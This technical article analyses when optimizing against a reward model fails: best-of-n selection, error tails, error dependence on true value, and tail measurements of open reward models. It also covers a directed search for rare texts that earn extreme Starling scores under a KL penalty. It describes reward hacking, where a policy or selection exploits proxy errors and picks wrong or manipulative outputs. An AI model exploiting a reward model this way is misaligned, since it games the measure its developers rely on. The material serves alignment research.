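The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were more likely to have a description of the function and more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, but less likely to contain examples or checks. Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have raised the scores. The outcome also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points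 less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A reward model that is safe to use with one language model may therefore be harmful with another.

### Choosing n in advance

Gui and colleagues then asked whether a developer could detect such cases beforehand. They split each pairing's prompts into two halves and measured the top-four excess on one half. If the excess was negative, they set n to the value between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half. Otherwise, they left n at 32. They tested this choice on the other half, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

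Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairings and 9.2 points over the six with a negative excess. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gain remained statistically significant for Eurus-7B, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B. A soft best-of-n that used ranks instead of raw scores, tuned on the same halves, gained 0.68 points over all pairings and 9.2 over the six, so the two methods performed about equally well.

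Rank accuracy predicted the need for a cap nearly as well as the top-four excess did. For nine of the 130 halves, the cap brought a statistically supported gain on the other half. A predictor's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen one of these nine as riskier than a randomly chosen one of the other 121. The AUC was 0.983 for the top-four excess and 0.972 for low rank accuracy, and with so few positive cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without knowing which answers are correct, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. This is expected for a method that depends only on ranks, since the spread of the scores doesn't indicate which answers have the top scores.

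In principle, the excess can reveal failures that rank accuracy misses. In simulations where errors were larger for worse answers, Gui and colleagues found a proxy with a rank accuracy of 0.83 that still picked answers of declining true value. PPE contained no such case, because the pairings with bad top scores also had poor rank accuracy. The excess also indicates which values of n are at risk, because the top eighth of the scores matters most when n is around 8. To check n = 1,000 in the same way, a developer would need at least 1,000 answers of known correctness for every prompt.

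## Errors that depend on the true value

The guarantee that selection never does worse than a random draw assumes that good and bad options have the same distribution of errors. So does the theorem that gains are unlimited under light-tailed errors. When the distributions differ, the overall tail of the error no longer determines the outcome. Strong selection then favours whichever true values have the heaviest-tailed errors, and those values can be high, average or low.

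### Noise on ordinary options only

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. The true value V is standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise X is zero, so the proxy measures V exactly. For every value of V, the error is light-tailed and has mean zero.

The table shows the average V of the options that score above a threshold. In the last column, every option has the same noise, so the error is independent of V.

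| Threshold | Noise only where V is between −1 and 1 | Same noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

The accurate scores help at a threshold of 1, because every option with V above 1 passes, but they do harm at higher thresholds. An exactly measured option passes a threshold of 10 only if V exceeds 10, which happens about 8 times in 10²⁴ draws. A noisy option passes about once in 2 million draws, so almost every option above that threshold is a mediocre one with a large error.

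The footnote gives the limit of the average V as zero, which would mean that strong selection gains nothing. The correct limit is 1. A noisy option with true value v needs an error above t − v, and the density of such an error is proportional to

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(tv/4) · exp(−v²/8).

The factor exp(tv/4) favours higher values of v more strongly as t grows, so the selected options concentrate near V = 1, the top of the noisy range. Selection therefore still yields a true gain, but that gain is capped.

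A small change to the example produces the result the footnote was meant to show. If only options with V between −1 and 0 have noise, the same calculation gives a limit of 0, the starting average. If only options with V between −2 and −1 have noise, the limit is −1, so strong selection does worse than a random draw. In both versions the errors are still light-tailed, unbiased and uncorrelated with V, so checking for a correlation between the errors and V would not reveal the problem.

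The example first appeared in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. According to the comment, selection under independent light-tailed errors succeeds "for the wrong reason", and its success is fragile. It depends on the proxy overrating the best options as much as it overrates the rest. Scoring the best options more accurately removes that boost.

### Scale beats shift

Gui and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that V is bounded and that, at each true value v, the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with v. If σ(v) is largest at a single value, the average V of options with a given score approaches that value as the score grows. The average V of the option chosen by best-of-n approaches the same value as n grows. If that value is below the average V of a randomly picked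 option, best-of-n does worse than random picking once n is large enough.

The reason is visible in the log-density of a score s at true value v, which is

−(s − v)² / (2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v),

up to a constant. The standard deviation multiplies a term in s², while the true value contributes only a term in s. Compare two ways of making a high score more likely, starting from V = 0 and σ = 1. At a score of 5, one extra unit of true value adds 4.5 nats to the log-density, and a 20% larger standard deviation adds 3.6. At a score of 10, the extra unit of value adds 9.5 nats and the larger standard deviation adds 15.1. However small the difference in spread, it outweighs any difference in value at a high enough score.

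The proposition doesn't cover the footnote's example, where V is unbounded and the standard deviation is at its maximum across a whole interval. The s² terms are equal within that interval, so the smaller term in s determines the limit, which is the top of the interval.

Some simple proxies have this defect. If the measurement error is proportional to the true value V, so that the proxy is U = V · (1 + noise), the largest errors fall on the values furthest from zero. When the lowest possible value is further from zero than the highest, best-of-n ends up selecting the lowest.

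Gui and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the true value in twelve of their best-of-n simulations. In six, the errors were larger for better options, and true value was highest at the maximum of 512 samples every time. In the other six, the errors were larger for worse options, and true value showed a statistically supported decline in four. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations, which left the selected options worse than the average random option.

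### Right and wrong answers

When a question has a checkable answer, the true value of any response is either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada treat best-of-n on such questions as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw.

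Going from one sample to two changes the outcome only if one answer is correct and the other wrong. If p is the share of correct answers and A is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, the second sample changes the success rate by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

With normal scores, A exceeds one half exactly when μc exceeds μw, so the means determine whether selection helps at first. With very many samples, the standard deviations determine whether it helps, because the highest of m normal scores is close to μ + σ√(2 ln m). Combining the comparison of means with the comparison of standard deviations gives four phases.

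| | Correct answers have the larger spread | Wrong answers have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers score higher on average** | Steady rise towards 100% | Rise, then fall towards 0% |
| **Wrong answers score higher on average** | Fall, then rise towards 100% | Steady fall towards 0% |

When the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with different spreads, the odds that an answer is correct have a single turning point as its score rises. Best-of-n accuracy can't have more turning points than those odds, so it changes direction at most once as n grows.

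The top right phase is the dangerous one, because a developer who tries a few samples sees an improvement. Yano and colleagues estimate where it reverses by setting μc + σc√(2 ln n) equal to μw + σw√(2 ln n), which gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and σc = 1, lowering σw, the spread of wrong answers, from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the turnover n* from about 7 to about 270,000.

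As Yano and colleagues note, n* is the number of samples at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, not the number that gives the highest success rate. The two can be far apart. Suppose that half of all answers are correct. If σw is 1.5, the success rate peaks at 65% with 5 samples, close to n*, then falls to 45% at n = 100 and 21% at n = 1,000. If σw is 1.2, it peaks at 78% near n = 100, although n* is more than two thousand times larger, and has fallen to 62% by n = 270,000. In this second case, with scores measured from the mean of the wrong answers, a score of about 3.3 is the strongest evidence of correctness. Higher scores are weaker evidence, and an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly wrong.

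The decline in the second case would be hard to notice, because at n = 250 the success rate is only a third of a percentage point below its peak. An experiment with a few hundred samples, such as the one Gui and colleagues ran on mathematics problems, could easily show no decline even if wrong answers had the heavier tail.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover competition and grade-school mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six open reward models, all near the top of a public ranking, scored the answers. Correct answers had higher average scores across the settings, and the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance, though a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was the main exception. Under the theory, success should rise and then fall when both conditions hold.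 Some of the measured curves followed this pattern, while others kept improving slowly or levelled off.

The variances are weaker evidence than the curves. A few wrong answers with extremely low scores would also raise the variance, without making any wrong answer more likely to score highest. Inferring the top scores from the variance assumes that the distribution stays normal far into the tail.

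When best-of-n is used, nobody knows which answers are correct, so the paper proposes a stopping rule that needs no labels. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, sampling stops once n reaches the estimated n*, but never before 32 answers. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model whose success rates fell most often, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the problem sets where best-of-n declined. It did not improve accuracy where best-of-n kept improving. Since n* can be far above the best n, the rule may stop much too late.

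### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

Results with labels such as "strong Goodhart" don't contradict the guarantee that independent errors never make selection worse than random, because these labels are used for results that rest on different assumptions and measure different things.

| Result | Assumption | True value V under strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak", El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Bounded V, independent exponential error | Levels off above its starting average |
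| "Strong", El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Bounded V, independent power-law error | Peaks, then returns to its starting average |
| "Infinite", El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Error has a heavier tail at lower V | Falls without limit |
| "Benign", Majka and El-Mhamdi | V and X jointly normal, V has the larger variance | Rises without limit |
| "Strong", Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential V, large errors mainly where V is low | Falls to its minimum |

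El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong effect harmful, but with independent errors the harm is a drop from the peak in average true value. The negative correlation in their definition means that options far above the threshold are worse on average than those just above it, so raising the threshold further loses value. The options above the threshold can still be better on average than a random draw.

For power-law errors, the paper derives a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. This threshold is roughly the top half at ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% at ρ = 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. With normal errors and ρ = 0.99, the correlation among the selected options stays clearly positive until the fraction falls to about one in 50 billion, and V continues to rise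 even beyond that.

The "infinite" case, which requires dependence, goes further than "scale beats shift" because optimizing the proxy can still fail when the error has the same variance at every level of V, if the tails have different shapes. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes an exercise with a similar result, in which worse options have larger errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The proxy is unbiased, but bad options with positive errors get all the highest scores.

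Majka and El-Mhamdi worked through two cases of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, and at high thresholds t the average V of the selected options is approximately

t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

The numerator is the covariance between V and the proxy. Under joint normality, the relationship in ordinary data therefore also holds at the extremes, so if the proxy correlates positively with V in ordinary data, optimizing it keeps raising V on average. Their assumption that V varies more than the error guarantees a positive correlation. Without that assumption, the correlation can be negative. For example, if V has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers true value by a quarter of a unit on average. But a developer could predict this failure, because the proxy would already correlate negatively with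 V among ordinary options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from this case that dependence doesn't change the outcome when V and the error are both light-tailed, but that is too general. In the footnote's example, V is normal and the error is normal wherever it isn't zero, but the two are not jointly normal. The gain stops at 1 instead of growing without limit.

Their second case has a V with an exponential distribution and mean 1, and an error that satisfies

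P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · (x^k − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

Across all options, the error has the power-law tail 1/x^k. With k = 2 and a threshold of 100, the average V of the selected options is about 0.0001, far below the starting average of 1. With k = 3 it is about 0.000001, so the lighter tail makes the outcome worse. This happens because an option needs a V of around 1/x^k to have a fair chance of an error above x, and that value shrinks as k grows.

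In this example the error is light-tailed at every fixed V above zero when k is 1 or more, and with k = 2 its tail falls as fast as a normal distribution's. The heavy overall tail comes only from mixing options with different V. V falls to the lowest value it can take, even though a histogram of all the errors would show a power law, which would lead someone to expect a return to the starting average.

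### The dispute over independence

In a review of Thomas and Kwa's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, director of AI research at ALTER, raised the main objection to the independence assumption. Kosoy welcomed the use of mathematics on the problem but found the model too artificial for most applications. Kosoy argued that proxies fail because they track the true value well in the ordinary domain for which people chose them, but elsewhere may be unrelated or even inversely related to it.

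Kosoy gives two examples. Smiling human faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifeless copies of humans far outnumber real ones. An expert judge can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy doesn't expect the effect of such manipulation to behave "like independent random noise at all".

Such a failure can be abrupt even when no distribution involved has a heavy tail. Suppose a judge gives each ordinary proposal a score equal to its true value, and these values are standard normal. One proposal in a million manipulates the judge. Those proposals have a true value of −5, but their scores are normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The average true value is then 3.9 among proposals that score above 4, −2.7 among those above 5, and −5.0 among those above 6.

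*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that real errors violate this assumption, for instance because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. Thomas and Kwa told other commenters who raised the point that they wanted to study the simplest form of Goodhart's law, in which someone selects on a true value plus noise. They found it interesting that selection can fail even when the error is independent of the true value. They considered the failure that Kosoy describes, often called extremal Goodhart, more important overall, but earlier work had already formalized it. They also couldn't find a simple assumption about dependence that would fit their model.

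They also defended independence as a rough approximation. Some features of a plan, such as a real solution to a technical problem, raise its rating by making it better. Others, such as an optimistic tone or sophisticated vocabulary, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of feature occur independently of each other, the error is roughly independent of the true value. This is plausible for tone and vocabulary, but much less so for manipulation, because a plan that deceives its judge probably has flaws that the deception conceals.

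Another commenter objected that a theorem with a weaker assumption would still need a realistic case in which that assumption holds. One reply suggested that perhaps selection can't lose all of its gain as long as the error is light-tailed at every level of V and V is reasonably well behaved. The modified footnote example, with noise only where V lies between −1 and 0, is a counterexample.

The essay also mentions that very good plans might be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. This helps at moderate thresholds, but if mediocre plans remain hard to evaluate, the highest scores go to mediocre plans with large errors, as in the footnote. To benefit from formal proofs under strong selection, a developer would have to reject plans without a proof instead of scoring both kinds on the same scale.

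By their 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues were using dependence between error and true value to explain why true value had fallen under optimization in earlier experiments. Their own measurements suggested that reward models have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed independent errors would not produce that fall. They think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also have features that people dislike, and they suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. They also leave open the possibility that a better search would find heavy tails.

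## Measured score tails of open reward models

The theorems don't establish which kind of tail real reward models have. The simplest way to find out is to score many texts and examine the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2024 with two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test. The models were Starling 7B-alpha, developed at Berkeley, and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B.

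Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Meta's chat model Llama 7B-chat generated by continuing five random tokens. (At one point in the paper's text, Llama is listed as the second scorer of the random sequences, but the plots show Starling.)

The choice of texts matters because the tail of a score depends on both the policy and the reward model. The results on KL penalties concern texts that the reference policy produces. Nobody would use a policy that emits random tokens, so Llama's texts are the more relevant sample, although continuing five random tokens is still quite different from answering a user.

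### Quantile plots and the Hill estimator

A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected at the same ranks under a reference distribution. If the scores follow that distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the points lie on a straight line. With the scores on the vertical axis, an upper tail heavier than the reference's bends the right end upwards, and a lighter one bends it downwards. The exponential is the most informative reference here because it is the border between light and heavy tails.

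The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, assumes that the tail is a power law and estimates how steep it is. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as r₁, r₂ and so on, choose a number k of top scores, and compute

H = (1/k) · Σ ln( rᵢ / rₖ₊₁ ), with i running from 1 to k.

If the tail falls like 1/x^ν, each logarithm averages 1/ν, so H estimates 1/ν, the tail index, with a standard error of about H/√k. A larger tail index means a heavier tail. The estimate is noisy when k is small, but a large k includes ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. Analysts therefore plot H for many values of k. The plot levels off if the tail follows a power law, whereas H keeps falling as the cutoff moves further out if the tail is light.

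The table shows what H would be in a very large sample.

| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Power law, 1/x⁵ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At the top 10%, the normal distribution has a higher estimate than the power law, so a single value of H reveals little.

The Hill estimator uses ratios of scores, so its estimate depends on where zero is, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For a standard normal sample, subtracting 1 from every score raises the estimate for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.21, while adding 10 to the original scores lowers it to 0.03.

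### Results for Pythia and Starling

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores on Llama's texts were also approximately normal, apart from a longer lower tail. The exponential plot of those scores bent downwards and the Hill estimates never levelled off, both of which indicate a light upper tail.

Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They skewed slightly to the right, and their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's. The exponential plot contained an outlier and was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimates settled near 0.20 at the highest scores and fluctuated at lower scores.

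Taken at face value, an estimate of 0.20 means a tail like 1/x⁵. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, independent errors with exponents of 4 and 6 made true value peak and then decline within 512 samples, so a tail this heavy would matter if it came from the error. But a normal distribution also gives 0.20 at some cutoff between the top 10% and the top 1%, and shifting the zero point can produce 0.20 at almost any cutoff. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimates consistent with a light tail. They also gave more weight to Llama's texts because they considered Llama a more realistic reference policy.

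### Skywork scores on mathematics problems

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined the upper tail of reward scores separately for each partial answer. They took two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, had the model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model.

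The middle of each distribution was irregular, but the top 20% closely followed the upper part of a normal curve. On a quantile plot, the straight-line fit had an R² of 0.9957 for one set and 0.9989 for the other. Nine more sets from other AIME problems looked similar, but Li and colleagues judged those fits by eye from histograms.

These values are good evidence against an exponential tail, for which the same plot would give an R² of about 0.97 in a large sample. They are weaker evidence against a mild power law. A Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, yet its top 20% would fit a normal curve with an R² of about 0.999. Most of the 1,000 scores in the top 20% lie just above the cutoff, where the two distributions hardly differ. All eleven sets also come from one small language model and one reward model.

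Li and colleagues instead studied the tail to guide a search method. If the tail follows a normal distribution, a few dozen scores are enough to predict the highest score among many answers, and the method uses such predictions to decide which partial answers to continue. They measured the method's success by the Skywork score itself and left the reward model's errors to future work.

### Hill estimates for bounded scores

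*Best-of-Tails* applies the Hill estimator to one prompt at a time. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out a power-law tail, so they apply the estimator to 1/(1 − r) instead. This quantity grows without limit as a score r approaches the ceiling. The estimate becomes

κ = (1/k) · Σ ln( (1 − rₖ₊₁) / (1 − rᵢ) ).

They calculated κ for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each and found that it varied widely. Their method selects more cautiously on prompts where κ is large.

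A large κ means many answers score close to the maximum. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, κ is 1. When κ is 0.1, only about one answer in 1,000 scores above 0.5. κ depends heavily on where the maximum is set. If it were set at 2 instead of 1 for those same evenly spread scores, κ for the top 32 of 1,024 answers would fall from 1 to below 0.02. Many reward models have no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one.

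The estimates also have limited precision. Hsu and colleagues recommend setting k to the square root of the number of answers, which gives k = 32 here and a standard error of about 18% of the estimate. They warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than 50 answers, and that scores clustered around several values can also distort them.

### Peaks over a threshold

Extreme value theory offers an alternative that doesn't depend on the zero point. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps the scores above a high threshold u and studies only the amounts by which they exceed it. For most common distributions, these exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

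P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where S is the score, σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. A positive ξ means a power law with exponent 1/ξ, ξ = 0 means an exponential decline, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit. On this scale, the κ of Hsu and colleagues corresponds to −ξ. The prompts they call heavy-tailed therefore have the most negative tail indices, at the opposite end from power laws.

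Both light and heavy tails can have an index of zero. In the limit, ξ = 0 for the normal and exponential distributions, and also for the lognormal and distributions with tails like exp(−√x), which are heavy-tailed. An estimate near zero therefore, at best, makes a power law with a small exponent unlikely.

### Three false alarms

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examines how easily such estimates go wrong. Zhou tested whether the tail index reveals differences between language models that the mean and the average of the worst tenth of scores do not. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Detoxify classifier rated each completion's toxicity. The study measured toxicity scores, not the errors of a reward model, but the statistical problems are the same.

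Telling two tail indices apart takes a lot of data. For a difference Δξ, the number of exceedances needed in each group is at least

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With ξ near zero and a difference of 0.10, this comes to about 1,570 exceedances per group. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, each group needs 31,400 scores. A difference of 0.05 requires four times as many.

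In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose input had added noise. The estimated indices were 0.69 and 0.97, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the 0.28 difference was about 0.26. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

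Those two estimates were also misleading, because Detoxify's scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1. At the 95th percentile, all four models had indices between 0.9 and 1.2, but an index of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which a bounded score can't have. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, was −1.01 because many of its scores were just below 1.

Zhou removed the problem with a logit transform, which replaces each probability p with ln(p/(1 − p)). At the 99th percentile, the indices were then between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits were acceptable. Zhou attributes the false reading to the upper limit. The relation between logits and probabilities probably contributed too. A small p is close to the exponential of its logit, so an exponential tail in the logit looks like a power law in p until p comes close to 1.

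The transform changes the measured tail. Training with a KL penalty, unlike best-of-n, responds to the size of the score, so the relevant tail is the one measured on the scale the optimizer uses.

The last false alarm depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, the estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. At the other four thresholds, no pair's difference met the criteria. Qwen's estimate varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the 0.139 difference was well within its normal fluctuation.

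### Zhou's protocol

To guard against such errors, Zhou accepts a difference in tail index only if it survives five checks:

- the two groups have practically the same mean;
- they have practically the same average over the worst tenth of scores;
- each has enough exceedances, with 500 as the minimum and the formula above as the guide;
- the generalized Pareto distribution fits both;
- both estimates change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

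The confidence intervals must then not overlap, and the difference must be larger than 0.10. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per group, these two criteria together detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time and a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time.

None of the six pairs passed, but this is only weak evidence that the models have equally heavy tails. Only one pair had averages similar enough for the comparison to count, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the minimum. Zhou had fixed the protocol in advance but switched to the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data. The protocol has also never confirmed a real difference outside simulations. When Zhou scored the same completions by their improbability under another language model, the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the groups.

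The same formulas show how precisely the tail index could have been estimated from the reward-model scores. With ξ near zero, the standard error of a single estimate is about 1/√n for n exceedances. The top 5% of Llama's 16,000 texts would give the index to within about 0.07 at 95% confidence, and the top 5% of a 5,000-score Skywork set to within about 0.12. A power law with exponent 10 has an index of 0.1, so one Skywork set could not reliably distinguish it from a normal tail. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues used raw scores, which have no upper limit, so they avoided the false reading that the Detoxify probabilities gave. They did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution, but their Hill plots are a rough check on stability.

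### From the score to the error

All these studies measured the tail of the score U. The theorems on thresholds and best-of-n depend on the tail of the error X, and the result of optimization depends on the joint distribution of X and the true value V. A favourable finding about one of these three properties doesn't settle the other two.

If X and V are independent, a light score tail does prove a light error tail. Choose a level c that V reaches in at least half of all answers. Any such answer with an error above u − c scores above u, so

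P(U > u) ≥ ½ · P(X > u − c).

A heavy tail in X would therefore appear in U as well.

The proof fails without independence. Since X = U − V, the error can be heavy-tailed while the score is light-tailed if a few disastrously bad answers still get ordinary scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be light-tailed even when X and V are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. But a program may, for example, contain a security flaw that the reward model can't recognize, and the damage from such flaws may follow a power law. Because the reward model doesn't score these programs higher than others, optimization doesn't particularly favor them, and a heavy-tailed error would not imply that optimizing the score is dangerous.

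A heavy score tail is equally ambiguous, because it may come from V. High scores would then be credible.

When answers can be checked, researchers can measure the error's tail directly. All wrong answers to a problem have the same true value, so differences between their scores are differences in error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. At high scores, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, a line that keeps getting steeper indicates a lighter tail, and a line that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. The tail measurements on Pythia, Starling and Skywork did not use correctness labels.

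Even this plot covers only the wrong answers, but selection also depends on the scores of the right ones. Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked normally distributed, yet a Starling 7B model was among those that chose worse programs than random selection would have. The shape of a score distribution can't reveal this kind of failure.

### Defects rarer than one in N

A pool of N samples gives almost no information about texts that occur less often than about once in N. If none of 16,000 texts has a certain defect, the defect's frequency could still be as high as 1 in 5,300 at 95% confidence. A defect that occurs once in 100,000 texts has only a 15% chance of appearing in a pool of that size.

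Gui and colleagues derive a related limit for best-of-n. Suppose two reward models select equally good answers at every score quantile except in the top fraction δ. If V lies between 0 and 1, their average true values under best-of-n differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ,

which is never more than nδ. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the difference is at most 0.003 for n = 256, but it can reach 0.63 for n = 100,000. An experiment with a few hundred samples therefore can't distinguish a sound reward model from one whose very highest scores all go to worthless answers. Gui and colleagues conclude that a curve which is still rising at the end of the pool should not be extended beyond it.

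Kwa and colleagues simulated selecting the best of up to 65,536 samples, with true value and error drawn independently from various distributions. In most cases, true value had twice the standard deviation of the error. When error followed a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and true value followed one with 10, true value kept improving into the tens of thousands of samples. By Theorem 5 it must eventually return to its starting average, but a test that stopped at 10,000 samples would have missed this decline.

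Training with a KL penalty can in principle exploit much rarer texts, such as the one-in-a-trillion answers in the earlier example. The policy would not produce them at the start, but each update changes it, so texts too rare to appear in any test of the reference policy may become common later. To examine such texts beforehand, a developer has to search deliberately for high scores.

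## Searching for rare inputs with extreme scores

A reward model's scores can look normally distributed in every sample and still make a KL penalty ineffective, if a tiny share of unusual texts gets enormous scores. Suppose ordinary answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while one answer in a billion contains an odd pattern and scores 100. A sample of 16,000 answers has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of including such an answer, and without one, every tail plot would indicate a light tail. But the probability of scoring 100 is one in a billion, or exp(−20.7), whereas under a normal distribution the probability of reaching 100 would be about exp(−5,000). The score has a maximum, so its tail is heavy only in the effective sense defined earlier, over the range an optimizer can reach.

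At β = 1, exponential tilting multiplies the odd answers' probability by exp(100), and the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. The odd answers still make up half of the policy's output at β = 4.8 and about 2% at β = 6. At β = 6, the penalty also blocks most legitimate improvement, since ordinary scores rise by only a sixth of a standard deviation.

Rare texts with extreme scores may well exist, because training does little to hold down the scores of texts that hardly appear in the reward model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that this data barely covered.

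### Directed search on Starling

Besides sampling, Kwa and colleagues ran an automatic search on Starling 7B, changing a 133-token text step by step to raise its score. The best text scored 2.238, which was 2.57 higher than the average of −0.333 for texts generated by Llama 7B-chat.

Llama would essentially never generate the text that the search found. It assigned the text a log-probability of −1,339.7, or about −10 nats per token. That is close to the −10.4 nats for a token picked uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

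Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that gives this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is

0.01 · (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats,

and its average score is higher by

0.01 · (2.238 + 0.333) = 0.026.

The paper prints both formulas with a wrong sign, but its results match the formulas given here. Threshold selection would achieve far more with the same divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy could produce only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts, which would raise the mean of a normally distributed score by almost 5 standard deviations.

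### Score excess and surprisal

The example illustrates a general criterion. Let s be a text's surprisal, which is minus its log-probability under the reference policy, and let Δ be the amount by which its score exceeds the reference policy's average. A policy that gives the text a small extra share α gains αΔ in average score. Its KL divergence is approximately

α · (s + ln α) + (1 − α) · ln(1 − α),

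which is close to αs when s is large. The gain per nat is therefore about Δ/s, whatever the share. For the Starling text this is 2.57/1,340, or 0.0019 units of score per nat. To raise the average by 1 for 1 nat, a text with this surprisal would need a score excess of roughly 1,340, more than 500 times what the search found.

With a penalty of strength β, the best share follows from setting the derivative of αΔ minus β times the divergence to zero, which gives

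α = 1 / (1 + exp(s − Δ/β)).

The share is negligible while Δ is well below βs, reaches one half at Δ = βs, and quickly approaches 1 above that. For the Starling text, the switch happens near β = 0.0019, where lowering β by 0.7% raises the share from 1% to 99%. At β = 0.01, the best share is around 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

This comparison leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, but an optimizer can also use KL divergence to favour better ordinary answers. If ordinary scores are normal with standard deviation σ, tilting them achieves an objective of σ²/(2β) above the starting average, while always giving the unusual text achieves Δ − βs. The unusual text can win at some β only if

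Δ > σ · √(2s).

At a surprisal of 1,340 nats, this means 52 standard deviations, assuming the normal curve continues that far. The odd answers in the opening example need only 6.4 standard deviations, and they reach 100.

The criterion also connects single texts to the tail of the score. Under a heavy tail, as in the earlier construction of policies with almost no KL divergence, the ratio of score to surprisal keeps increasing as the score rises. For a real model, this increase must stop somewhere. If no text scores more than M above the average, the penalty β allows only texts with a surprisal below about M/β to gain a large share.

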